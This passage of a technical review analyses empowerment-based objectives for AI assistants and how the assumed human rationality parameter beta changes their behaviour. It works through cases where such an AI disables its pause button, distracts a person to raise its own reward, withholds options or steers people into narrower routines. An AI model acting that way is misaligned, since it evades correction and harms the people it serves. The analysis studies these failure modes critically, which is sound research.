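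### ESR: learning from what the person does

ESR replaces imagined random actions with the person's observed ones. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains the assistant in a loop:

1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program stores what happened.
2. One neural network looks at the state, the assistant's action and the person's action, and learns to pick out the future state that really followed from a batch of candidates. This is *contrastive learning*. Up to a constant, the network's score converges on the logarithm of how much likelier that future is after this moment than in general.
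3. A second network learns the same task without seeing the person's action.
4. The assistant's reward is the first score minus the second, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to earn more of it.

The difference in step 4 estimates the logarithm of

P(future state, given state and person's action) / P(future state, given state)

Averaged over outcomes, this reward is the mutual information in effective empowerment. In the example of the switch with two lamps, if a wire is broken and the lamps light at random, knowing the switch's position doesn't help predict the lamp, so the reward is 0. If the assistant fixes the wire and the person uses both positions equally often, the first network predicts the right lamp with certainty and the second gives it a probability of 50%, so the reward rises to ln 2, or 0.69 nats (own arithmetic; a nat is 1.44 bits).

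The loop contains no β, so ESR assumes whatever degree of rationality the person happens to have.

This is a problem when people are very reliable, because their effective empowerment can be close to zero. Whenever the state fully determines the person's action, the ratio above is 1 and its logarithm is 0, whatever the assistant does. For example, if the person always leaves the switch in the same position, both networks make the same prediction whether or not the wire is broken, and the assistant gets no reward for mending it.

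The reward signal remains if the goal varies and the networks can't see it, because the person's actions are then unpredictable to networks that don't know what the person wants. Otherwise the signal depends on the person's mistakes. At β = 3, the ESR reward is 0.20 bits when the diner orders the dish they want and 4.53 bits when they order another by accident (own arithmetic). If an assistant could lower the diner's β from 3 to 1, perhaps by distracting them, its average reward would rise from 0.76 to 1.83 bits while the diner's success rate fell from 87% to 48%, and nothing in the objective discourages this.

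The paper's geometric picture of ESR represents each action as a point, the distribution of futures that the action produces, and treats mutual information as the distance from the average of these points to the furthest one. But mutual information is the average distance, weighted by how often the person takes each action. The average equals the maximum only if every action the person uses is equally far away, as happens under the policy that achieves channel capacity. In the menu example, both are 2 bits at β = 0. At β = 5 with one fixed goal, the average is 0.17 bits and the maximum is 7.24 (own arithmetic). The picture of an assistant that enlarges the range of possible futures therefore describes channel capacity better than it describes what ESR maximises.

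### ESR's experiments

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* first reuses the grid with trapped people, placing 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks in it. With 2 blocks, AvE and ESR eventually did about equally well, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

The second test is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program that imitates recorded human play takes the person's part. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

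| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32%. In the Cramped Room, AvE got less than a tenth of the random assistant's reward, although the paper says only that AvE does no better than random. AvE probably did badly because random rollouts in a kitchen produce many different arrangements of onions and plates, few of which are useful for cooking. In one of ESR's games, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

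The person in Overcooked always wants finished dishes, so the variety in ESR's signal presumably comes from variability in the imitated play. A more skilled and consistent cook might have given the assistant less to learn from. The experiments don't test this, because neither the AvE paper nor the ESR paper varies β. The AvE paper varies the bonus weight c from 0.00001 to 10 and tries four types of faulty pilot at one setting each. The ESR paper varies the number of blocks and the kitchen, mentions β only in its theory, and reports no tests with real people.

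It does discuss the more basic objection that people often want things that reduce their options. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel, but a couple who want a child would not want an assistant to try to prevent them from having one.

### The theorem linking empowerment to reward

The theory in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tries to show that effective empowerment is nonetheless a reasonable stand-in for what people want. If E is effective empowerment in nats and J is the average reward the person obtains, the theorem states that

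√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E

where e is 2.718. A person with a lot of effective empowerment must therefore be getting at least a certain reward. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational with some β above 0. The values in the exponent are noisy values (the paper calls them soft, but its formula contains no bonus for having options), and the discounted returns are normalised so that they lie between 0 and 1.
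- The person could have any priorities. The rewards of the different states are a random division of a fixed total, with every division equally likely. The paper calls this *skill coverage*.
- Every state remains reachable (*ergodicity*).
- The discount factor γ is "sufficiently large".

The proof has three steps. First, when γ is close to 1, the future state in the definition of E usually lies so far ahead that the direct effect of the present action has worn off. Second, the action then gives information about that state only through the person's goals, because it is a clue to what they want, and what they want determines where they spend their time. Third, information can't increase along such a chain, so the action carries at most as much information about the distant future as it does about the reward function.

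Next, the proof limits how much an action can reveal about the reward function. The amount revealed is the entropy of the person's actions to someone who doesn't know their rewards, minus the entropy to someone who does. With k actions, the first entropy is at most ln k. The second can't be much lower than ln k if β is small, because a Boltzmann-rational person is then unpredictable even to someone who knows what they want. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the second entropy is at least ln k − (β/e)², so the action reveals at most (β/e)² nats.

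The last step multiplies this limit by J², which gives E ≤ (βJ/e)², and takes the square root.

For a given E, the guaranteed reward is inversely proportional to β. If E is 0.1 nats, the theorem guarantees a J of at least 0.86 at β = 1, 0.086 at β = 10 and 0.0086 at β = 100 (own arithmetic). The guarantee is therefore weaker for people who choose more carefully, and uninformative for a perfect chooser, but the reward they actually get isn't necessarily lower.

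The first of these guarantees can't be met. Under skill coverage, someone who could stay in their favourite state forever would average 0.75 in a world with two states and 0.15 in a world with 25 (own arithmetic). If the theorem is right, a person with β = 1 can therefore never have an E of 0.1 nats in a world with more than one state.

E and J also change with β, so one can't hold E fixed and read the guarantee off as β varies. The menu with four equally likely goals shows this, if we use the information that an order carries about the goal, which is the quantity in the proof's second step (own arithmetic):

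| β | Information about the goal (nats) | Guaranteed success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 93% | 48% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 84% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.27 | 61% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 32% | 99.99% |

The guarantee is false at β = 1. The menu exposes a gap in the proof, but it doesn't refute the theorem because it is a single choice without a long run. The limit in the second step depends on the range between the best and worst options. The last step replaces that range with the average reward, which is smaller, and the proof doesn't justify the replacement.

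### What "sufficiently large γ" does to the person

The theorem requires a large enough γ but doesn't specify a threshold. Because the returns are normalised, a single step counts for less as γ approaches 1. Suppose a person decides at every step which of two rooms to spend the next step in. At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, they pick the better room at most 50.25% of the time. At any fixed β, this limit approaches 50% as γ approaches 1, so the theorem's condition pushes the person towards choosing at random.

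At γ = 0.99 and β = 1, E in this example is about 0.005 nats, which guarantees a J of at least 0.19. The person's actual J is about 0.5, but only because choosing between the rooms by coin toss earns 0.5 on average. The paper describes the rewards as averaging zero, which doesn't fit its claim that returns lie between 0 and 1. If we subtract the average, J falls to about 0.0008, far below the guarantee, and raising γ to 0.999 doesn't help (own arithmetic). The proof breaks down here because it compares E and J in the limit, where both are zero once the average is subtracted, and assumes the same inequality holds just before the limit.

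Raising β in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) would keep the person equally careful, but the guarantee is divided by β, so it would shrink by the same factor.

ESR's experiments used γ = 0.9. A version with γ = 0, which maximized only the immediate reward, did far worse. This result supports planning ahead, but it isn't evidence for the theorem.

Even a valid guarantee of this form wouldn't show that raising E helps people. At β = 10, raising E from 0.01 to 0.1 nats would raise the guaranteed J from 0.027 to 0.086, but the actual J could fall from 0.5 to 0.1 without violating either guarantee (own arithmetic). ESR's success in Overcooked is a better argument for it.

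### Successors that use language models

Language models made it possible to apply effective empowerment to text. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use contrastive networks like ESR's to measure how much language-model agents control their surroundings. They say ESR's theorem inspired their hypothesis that more empowered agents are more capable. On grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the networks' estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with the calculated values. Effective empowerment also rose and fell with average task reward.

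Song and colleagues observed this correlation in agents with randomly chosen goals, and measured empowerment without reference to those goals. Varied goals keep a competent agent's actions varied, whereas an incompetent agent often wastes moves, for example by walking into a box. On the menu, by contrast, effective empowerment falls as a person with one fixed goal becomes more reliable. The result therefore supports effective empowerment as a sign of competence when goals vary, but is weak evidence about someone who wants the same thing every day.

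*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains an assistant to complete a programmer's code. Its method, Empower, cuts finished programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write exactly that much. The assistant thus learns to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

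An action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so that entropy is an upper limit on effective empowerment. If the next piece of text is predictable, writing it gives the programmer little effective empowerment, so the assistant may as well write it. Ellis and colleagues therefore treat low effective empowerment as a reason for the assistant to take over, whereas ESR treats it as something to avoid. Their approach handles predictable people better. When the diner in the menu example always orders the same dish, ESR has nothing to learn, while an Empower-style assistant would place the order.

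Empower assumes no β either, but it can't distinguish a decision from noise. A programmer who picks variable names at random is as unpredictable as one who is choosing between two algorithms, and the assistant would hold back in both cases. (The β in the paper's scoring formula is a penalty for text the person has to write, and has nothing to do with rationality.)

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 programming problems, with a large language model standing in for the programmer. Depending on the assistant model, Empower's success rate was 10% to 66% higher than the best baseline's when Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer, and 68% to 151% higher when Gemma-3-27B did (own arithmetic from the published rates). The smallest gain, from 19.8% to 21.8%, is about the size of the standard error. Researchers who replace the Boltzmann-rational person with a language model therefore still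 make a modelling choice that can change the result, but they can no longer vary it through a single number like the temperature.

In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer Empower to an untrained assistant that wrote up to 20 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. Empower also made fewer and shorter suggestions. The study is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops early, but weaker evidence that they had more control over the finished program, which none of these figures measures.

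*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a reason to keep working on such training signals. It tests the preference models that score an assistant's answers during training on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Selecting more strongly for answers with high preference scores neither reduced the rate of disempowering replies nor increased it much. Sometimes the preference model scored a potentially disempowering reply above a harmless one, perhaps because people like such replies in the short term. The paper calls for preference models that explicitly include empowerment, and building one would require deciding whose behaviour to compute empowerment on.

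### Harm to bystanders

AvE and ESR each serve one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander whom the assistant has no instruction to help. On a small grid with boxes and walls, an assistant learns either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. Yang and colleagues then check whether the bystander's empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment was:

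| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The differences between the two columns are significant only in the last two rows. The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so the percentages measure how often the bystander suffered a loss but not how large it was.

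The paper defines empowerment using the policies that the user, bystander and assistant actually follow, but the estimate does not use those policies. For each possible first action by one person, everyone else moves at random, and then everyone moves at random for two more steps. The estimate therefore treats the bystander as if β = 0, while the bystander in the simulation follows a planned route to the goal, which is close to infinite β.

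The mismatch probably makes the measurement possible. Apart from ties between equally good routes, a planner's position and goal determine its next move, so its effective empowerment would be about zero with any assistant, and no assistant could lower it. With random actions, the estimate instead measures how many places the layout lets the bystander reach. This is sensible to measure, but it is closer to AvE's score than to effective empowerment. Because the assistant also moves at random in the estimate, an assistant that is about to block a corridor doesn't lower the bystander's score until it has moved closer or blocked it.

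The same assumption may explain the 27% and 96% figures in the table. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements interfere with its work for the user. The empowerment-raising assistant models the bystander as moving at random, so it gains less from stopping them. If this is right, its restraint depends partly on setting β to zero in its model of the bystander, and might disappear under a more realistic one.

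Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The sum weights both people equally, and Yang and colleagues see no obvious way to choose better weights. Heitzig and Potham write that the empowerment literature lacks a rule for combining several people's scores, and they include such a rule in their own objective.

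## Assistants that plan on a goal-attainment power metric

An assistant that maximises effective empowerment can score higher when a person makes mistakes, whereas mistakes lower the score of the AI that Heitzig and Potham propose, because it plans using a metric of people's power to attain their goals. This AI's model of how people would pursue their possible goals includes β, so β affects how many options the AI offers, whether it asks before acting, and whether it lets people pause it.

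### From the person's β to the AI's decision

In the 2025 version of the theory, the AI evaluates a situation in five steps:

1. For each goal a person might have, it calculates what each of the person's actions is worth to them. The simulated person expects the AI to do the worst thing its commitments allow.
2. It puts these values into the Boltzmann rule with the person's β and mixes in habit, which gives the probability of each action.
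3. It uses these probabilities and its own planned behaviour to predict how often the person would reach each goal.
4. It combines these chances into the person's goal-attainment power, with the exponent ζ favouring reliable goals.
5. It combines power across people and over time, and favours actions that lead to higher totals. It follows a soft rule here too, with a rationality parameter of its own.

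β enters at step 2, and every later step depends on it. In the revised theory of August 2026, Heitzig and Potham leave the model of human behaviour to the designer. They offer the mix of habit and Boltzmann choice as an example, and their worked cases use either a Boltzmann-rational person or one with a fixed error rate.

They model human error partly for realism, since people explore, carry out actions imperfectly, lack information and think less well in some situations than in others. But the 2025 paper says the model is mainly meant to give the AI the right incentives. An AI that assumes people always choose perfectly has no reason to simplify a choice or check whether an order was a mistake.

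One of the paper's examples shows that the incentives don't always favour the person. The AI can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. It can do A immediately, or it can label two buttons and commit to obeying them. If it does A, A is certain and B is impossible, so the person's power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons, the person reaches either goal with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β)), and their power with ζ = 2 is 1 + 2 log₂ p. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will label the buttons unless β is too small or ζ too large.

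With ζ = 2, the AI does task A without asking when β is below a threshold of about 0.88. If the person is equally likely to want either task, doing A is right only 50% of the time, whereas a person with labelled buttons would get the right task 62% of the time at β = 0.5 (own arithmetic, ignoring the option to press neither button).

β also affects who gets help, because the AI gives more weight to people with less power. Suppose two people face the same four-option menu, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 3. With the 2025 paper's weighting, a small gain in power counts more than three times as much if it goes to the first person (own arithmetic). An AI that underestimated β for a group of people would therefore give that group more help than its designers intended.

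### How many options to offer

Suppose the AI can offer any number k of options, each leading to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. With the menu formula for p, the person's power is

log₂ k + ζ × log₂ p = log₂ k + ζβ × log₂ e − ζ × log₂(e^β + k − 1)

A longer menu raises the first term, because the person can reach more goals. It also raises the amount subtracted at the end, because the person makes more mistakes. Treating k as continuous and setting the derivative to zero gives

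1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Heitzig and Potham contrast this with an AI that maximises channel capacity, which would offer as many options as it could. The best menu sizes, with the person's chance of choosing the intended option in brackets, are as follows (own arithmetic, rounded to the best whole number):

| β | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 options (58%) | 2 options (73%) | 1 option (100%) |
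| 3 | 38 options (35%) | 19 options (53%) | 10 options (69%) |
| 5 | 295 options (34%) | 147 options (50%) | 74 options (67%) |

With ζ = 2, the setting that Heitzig and Potham favour, a person with β = 3 or 5 gets the intended option only about half the time. At the best menu size, the chance of getting the intended option is close to (ζ − 1)/ζ unless β is small. If someone becomes a better chooser, the AI lengthens the menu until they fail about as often as before. This failure rate may be hard to reconcile with Heitzig and Potham's description of their AI as one that avoids overwhelming people with options.

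Near the best menu size, the AI has little reason to prefer one size to another. At β = 3, every menu with 12 to 32 options scores within 0.1 bits of the maximum, although the person chooses correctly 65% of the time from 12 options and 39% of the time from 32 (own arithmetic).

The result also depends on outcomes arriving quickly. If each dish took ten steps to arrive and the person discounted at γ = 0.9, the value gap would shrink from 1 to 0.35. At β = 3, the AI would then offer 2 dishes instead of 19 (own arithmetic).

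Splitting the choice into stages can increase the person's power. A person with β = 3 who chooses from 16 dishes at once gets the intended one 57% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. If the AI sorts the dishes into four categories of four and asks for the category first, the figures rise to 71% and 3.0 bits, even if the person choosing a category takes into account that they may then pick the wrong dish (own arithmetic). The limit of 19 therefore applies only when all the options appear together.

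The options must also differ from one another. An AI that planned with the plain Boltzmann rule would count a second tomato soup on the menu as a full extra way for someone ordering the fish to choose wrongly. The nested model that Pitis discusses would largely avoid this.

### When more options mean less power

Because a longer menu has both a benefit and a cost, β can decide whether the AI appears to help or harm someone by adding options. Going from two options to four changes measured power, with ζ = 2, by

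1 + 2 × log₂((e^β + 1) / (e^β + 3))

The change is −0.24 bits at β = 1 and +0.74 bits at β = 3, and it is zero when e^β = 1 + 2√2, or β ≈ 1.34. Channel capacity rises by exactly 1 bit at every β (own arithmetic).

Doubling a menu of k options raises power only if e^β is above 1 + √2 × k, so longer menus need a higher β. Going from 10 options to 20 raises power if β is above 2.7, and going from 100 to 200 does if β is above 5.0 (own arithmetic). A researcher who is confident that β lies between 2 and 4 can be sure that going from 2 options to 4 raises power, but not that going from 10 to 20 does.

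Heitzig and Potham normally count the person's present state as a goal already attained. Doing so here reduces the two changes to −0.12 and +0.52 bits but leaves the threshold and the best menu size unchanged (own arithmetic).

Whether extra options raise or lower power also depends on ζ. With ζ = 3, the threshold for going from two options to four rises to β ≈ 1.90. With ζ = 1, extra options raise power at every β above zero (own arithmetic). The AI's reluctance to offer long menus therefore requires both human error and a preference for reliable goals.

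That preference is plausible when it favors two certain outcomes over two coin tosses, but less clearly so when it leads the AI to remove options from a menu. Suppose a diner with β = 1 is equally likely to want any of four dishes. With all four on the menu, the diner gets the wanted dish 47.5% of the time. If the AI removes two, a diner who wants one of the remaining dishes gets it 73% of the time, but a diner who wants a removed dish never does, so the average falls to 37% (own arithmetic). The AI would still record a gain in power.

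The AI would also have no basis for deciding which two dishes to remove. Under the theory's neutrality axiom, power depends only on how many goals a person can reach and how reliably, not on which goals they are. That suits an AI that has no information about what people want, but the AI may then remove the most popular dish as readily as the least popular.

### The price of a wrong β

An AI that assumes the wrong β offers the wrong number of options. The table shows the power a person would actually have in each case, in bits, with ζ = 2 (own arithmetic):

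| True β | AI assumes 1 and offers 2 options | AI assumes 3 and offers 19 | AI assumes 5 and offers 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −4.35 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 2.40 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 5.22 |

If the true β is 3, an assistant that assumes 1 gives the person about 1.5 bits less power than one that assumes the correct value, and an assistant that assumes 5 gives about 1.3 bits less. The two mistakes feel very different to the person. Assuming 1 leads to a menu of two dishes, where the person gets the one they want 95% of the time if it is on the menu and has no chance of getting it otherwise. Assuming 5 leads to a menu of 147, where they get the dish they want 12% of the time.

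Unless β is small, the loss depends almost entirely on how far the assumed value is from the true one. The loss is about 0.35 bits for an error of 1 and about 1.25 bits for an error of 2, and each further unit of error adds up to 1.4 bits (own arithmetic). A rough estimate of β is therefore good enough for choosing a menu, as long as it is not off by several units.

An overestimate of the person's power is harder for the AI to notice from its own calculations, because the results look good. In the example, an AI that assumes β = 5 predicts 5.2 bits of power where the person has 1.1, and one that assumes β = 1 predicts 0.1 bits where the person has 0.9. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, similarly note that their theorems apply to the actual person only as far as the AI's model of that person is accurate.

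### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham replace β with a fixed error rate ε to analyse how often an AI should double-check an order. The person orders task A or B, then the AI asks them to confirm it a set number of times, and any disagreement restarts the process. Each question catches some mistakes but causes delay, and the person may wrongly reject a correct order.

With n = the number of confirmations plus one, the person's discounted chance of getting the intended task is

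γ^n × (1 − ε)^n / (1 − γ^n × (1 − (1 − ε)^n − ε^n))

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 10%, the AI does best to ask for one confirmation. The 2025 paper gives two for the same figures, because its formula doesn't discount the first round, which makes extra questions look cheaper. Other error rates give the following (own arithmetic):

| Error rate | Confirmations, 2025 formula | Confirmations, 2026 formula | Intended task done, 2026 formula, ignoring delay |
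|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 98.8% |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 98.5% |
| 30% | 2 | 2 | 92.7% |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | 77.1% |
| 48% | 1 | 1 | 54.0% |

As Heitzig and Potham predict, the number rises with the error rate and then falls, because a very unreliable person keeps rejecting correct orders. They assume the AI considers only the person's present power. If it also considered the future, it would ask more often, because a person who hasn't yet committed to A or B can still choose.

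The 2025 paper treats ε as a stand-in for the person's bounded rationality and assumes that β mostly determines it. But a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and confirmation lowers the stakes of every step. A wrong order no longer matters much because the person can cancel it, and rejecting a correct order only means starting again.

Putting β back into the model reverses the result. Suppose the right task is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, there is no discounting, and the person allows for their later mistakes. The chance that the AI does the intended task is then as follows (own calculation):

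| β | No confirmation | One confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |

At β = 2.2, the person makes an error 10% of the time without confirmation. When the AI asks for confirmation, the person gives the right order only 60% of the time and then confirms it only 57% of the time. An AI that planned on this model would act at once rather than ask for one confirmation. Whether confirmation helps therefore depends on whether people stay careful when they know they can correct a mistake, and choosing between β and ε means assuming an answer.

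### Risky options and the pause button

The same modelled errors can lead the AI to withhold options. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. The pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise reach 100 goals and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million.

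Few people would object to that. But a Boltzmann-rational person for whom refusing the pill is worth 1 more than taking it would need a β of at least 13.8 to be that reliable (own arithmetic). At the values of β in the tables above, the AI would therefore withhold the pill from everyone. It would also be very cautious about other options that risk permanent harm, even for people who want them and understand the danger.

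A similar calculation determines whether the AI lets a person switch it off. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person has 100 bits of power while the AI is active and 90 while it is paused. The AI leaves its pause button working if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven, and otherwise disables it. It also disables a button that would destroy the AI, unless the person is very unlikely to press it.

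The paper takes the probability of pressing the pause button as given. If a Boltzmann-rational person prefers to keep the AI running, with a value gap of 1, and presses the button only by mistake, the AI leaves the button working only if it assumes a β above 2.3 (own arithmetic). Designers who chose a low β out of caution about human judgement could therefore make the AI harder to pause.

### Steering people towards a higher β

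Heitzig and Potham intend the AI to favour states where β is high, since they want it to improve people's thinking. The incentive is strong because, with ζ = 2 and the best menu for each β, a person has 0.1 bits of power at β = 1, 2.4 at β = 3 and 5.2 at β = 5. The AI therefore can't compensate for a low β by adding options.

Teaching is the most attractive way to raise β, and Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach useful skills, though they call this an intuition and don't derive it. A fixed β can't represent teaching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that Boltzmann rationality isn't a model of learning. The designer therefore has to specify how β, or the person's knowledge of what the options are worth, changes with practice.

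The AI can also raise β by moving people into situations where choosing is easy. Suppose it moves a person from a varied life with 20 options and β = 2 into a quiet routine with four of those options and β = 5. Measured power rises from 0.65 to 1.94 bits. But if the person is equally likely to want any of the 20 outcomes, their chance of getting what they want falls from 28% to 20% (own arithmetic).

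If the AI could instead teach this person to choose among all 20 options with β = 5, their power would rise to 3.97 bits. But teaching takes time, and the AI discounts the future. If the person's β stays at 2 until the lessons end, the AI prefers teaching to the routine only if the lessons take at most 41 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, or at most three steps at 0.9 (own arithmetic, with the theory's other weights set to 1).

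Errors in the AI's estimates of β make this worse, because the AI seeks out the states where its estimate is highest. Suppose it chooses between ten situations in which the person's true β is 2, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 3.5 on average. An AI that relied on this estimate would offer 32 options where six would be best (own arithmetic). Heitzig and Potham suggest that the AI might estimate β from observations, and cite research on detecting mental workload from brain recordings. But low workload could mean either that a person has mastered a task or that nothing in their life requires much thought.

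### Caveats and evidence

Heitzig and Potham (2025) warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, and they list β among the parameters most exposed to such "wishful thinking". They call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail, and for tests with real people. Heitzig (2025), in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, says that an AI that fully maximised the metric would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model.

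For this reason they want the AI to maximise power only softly, so that it doesn't push any one measure to an extreme. Soft maximisation helps when the AI's scores contain small errors, but it protects less well against a wrong β, which can change the scores by several bits. Under the 2026 decision rule, with the AI's own rationality parameter at 5 (the value in the 2025 experiment) and the other weights at 1, a one-bit difference in score makes the AI 32 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring action (own arithmetic).

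The same β may also allow the simulated person to behave in more than one way. If a person can return to the same state, expecting to make errors can be self-fulfilling, because someone who expects to leave a good situation by mistake soon has little reason to be careful now. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a person who earns 1 for every step they stay in a room and nothing once they leave. At γ = 0.99 and β = 0.2, the model has three solutions, in which the person stays with a probability of 63%, 93% or almost 100% at each step (own calculation, which differs from the paper's figures). The 2026 version avoids the problem by assuming that no state recurs.

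The choice of goals can also distort the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this happens when a list splits some goals into many more variants than others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the metric can game the choice of its own goal list, and they don't claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective on its own.

The experimental evidence is limited. In the 2025 paper's only experiment, a robot on a small grid learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without knowing the person's goal. But the experiment didn't test the Boltzmann model, because the simulated person made random moves at a rate that fell to 10% during training. According to the paper's supplement, which describes a neural-network version, training converged more stably with this method than with a Boltzmann policy.

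A planned companion to the 2026 paper is meant to estimate the metric at scale and test it empirically, but it doesn't appear to be out yet. The later paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is separate from that companion, and its simulations use perfect choosers, so they don't show how the metric behaves as β changes.

Independent criticism of the β-dependent results also seems to be lacking. A common objection to empowerment objectives in general is that people want fun, company and freedom from suffering for their own sake, not as means to more power. An AI that maximised their power would then pursue a different goal from theirs, even if it knew their β exactly.

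## Estimating β and reporting a range

The ranking of two AI behaviours can reverse at β ≈ 2.8, and the best menu for someone with β = 3 is far too long for someone with β = 1. A researcher who reports results like these needs evidence about β. The researcher can get it from people's choices if they know what the options are worth to those people.

### Fitting β when the rewards are known

Suppose a researcher promises a diner a prize for ordering one particular dish from the four-option menu, so that this dish is worth 1 and the others 0. The diner orders it 18 times out of 20. *Maximum-likelihood estimation* picks the β that makes these orders most probable. The logarithm of their probability is

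18 × β − 20 × ln(e^β + 3)

This is largest when p, the probability of the intended order, equals the observed 90%. The menu formula then gives β = ln(0.9 × 3 / 0.1) = ln 27, or about 3.3.

Twenty orders leave a lot of uncertainty. An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every β that gives the observed orders a log-probability within 1.92 of the maximum, here 2.1 to 5.1. If the diner got 180 of 200 orders right, the interval would shrink to between 2.9 and 3.8. If they got all 20 right, the best-fitting β would be infinite, and the data would rule out only values below about 3.4 (own arithmetic).

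A choice between two options is most informative about β when β times the value gap between them is about 2.4, which means the person picks the better option 92% of the time (own arithmetic). The researcher doesn't know β in advance, so it makes sense to offer choices with a range of value gaps. This also tests whether one β fits them all.

Choice models are harder to fit to people who choose almost at random. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* tested its fitting method on simulated choices with inverse temperatures from 1 to 36. The method recovered the true values well, except when the inverse temperature was very low.

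Any mistake in the assumed rewards also affects the fitted β. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits a rationality parameter to language models' choices, using payoffs that include a bonus of 2 for bluffing. The game itself has no such bonus, so the paper doesn't compare its estimates with human ones.

### When the rewards are unknown

Choices determine only the product of β and the value gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that researchers therefore can't identify β without a calibration reward function.

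Sometimes it is enough to know the product of β and the value gap between options. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time when tired and 88% when rested, that product is twice as large when they are rested. A researcher who assumes the person's tastes didn't change can conclude that β doubled. Similarly, if an AI influences shoppers by changing prices, a researcher can vary prices and measure how much each dollar changes the log-odds of buying. The researcher can then predict the AI's influence without separating β from the value of a dollar, as long as the AI affects shoppers only through prices.

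Even the sign of β is an assumption. Tan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that preferring simpler explanations of behaviour doesn't rule out the hypothesis that people act against their own preferences. Someone who orders the fish 90% of the time might value it at 1 and have a β of 3.3, or value it at −1 and have a β of −3.3. On the standard menu, where the person values one dish at 1, goal-attainment power (with ζ = 2) is 1.7 bits for β = 3.3 and −10.7 bits for β = −3.3 (own arithmetic). Nobody takes the second hypothesis seriously, but the choice data alone can't rule it out.

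### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted β separately to three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, in which a person steers through a grid; comparisons, in which they choose between two routes; and emergency stops, in which they decide when to halt a robot. For calibration, the person gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. The program then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

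With simulated Boltzmann-rational people, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It worked much better than the default of 1 when the feedback was very noisy. (As printed, the formula for demonstrations doesn't divide the soft value's bonus for having options by β, so it matches the standard soft value only at β = 1.)

Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven real users, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request, because β then affected both what it asked and how it interpreted the answers. Seven users are too few to estimate how large these benefits would be for people in general.

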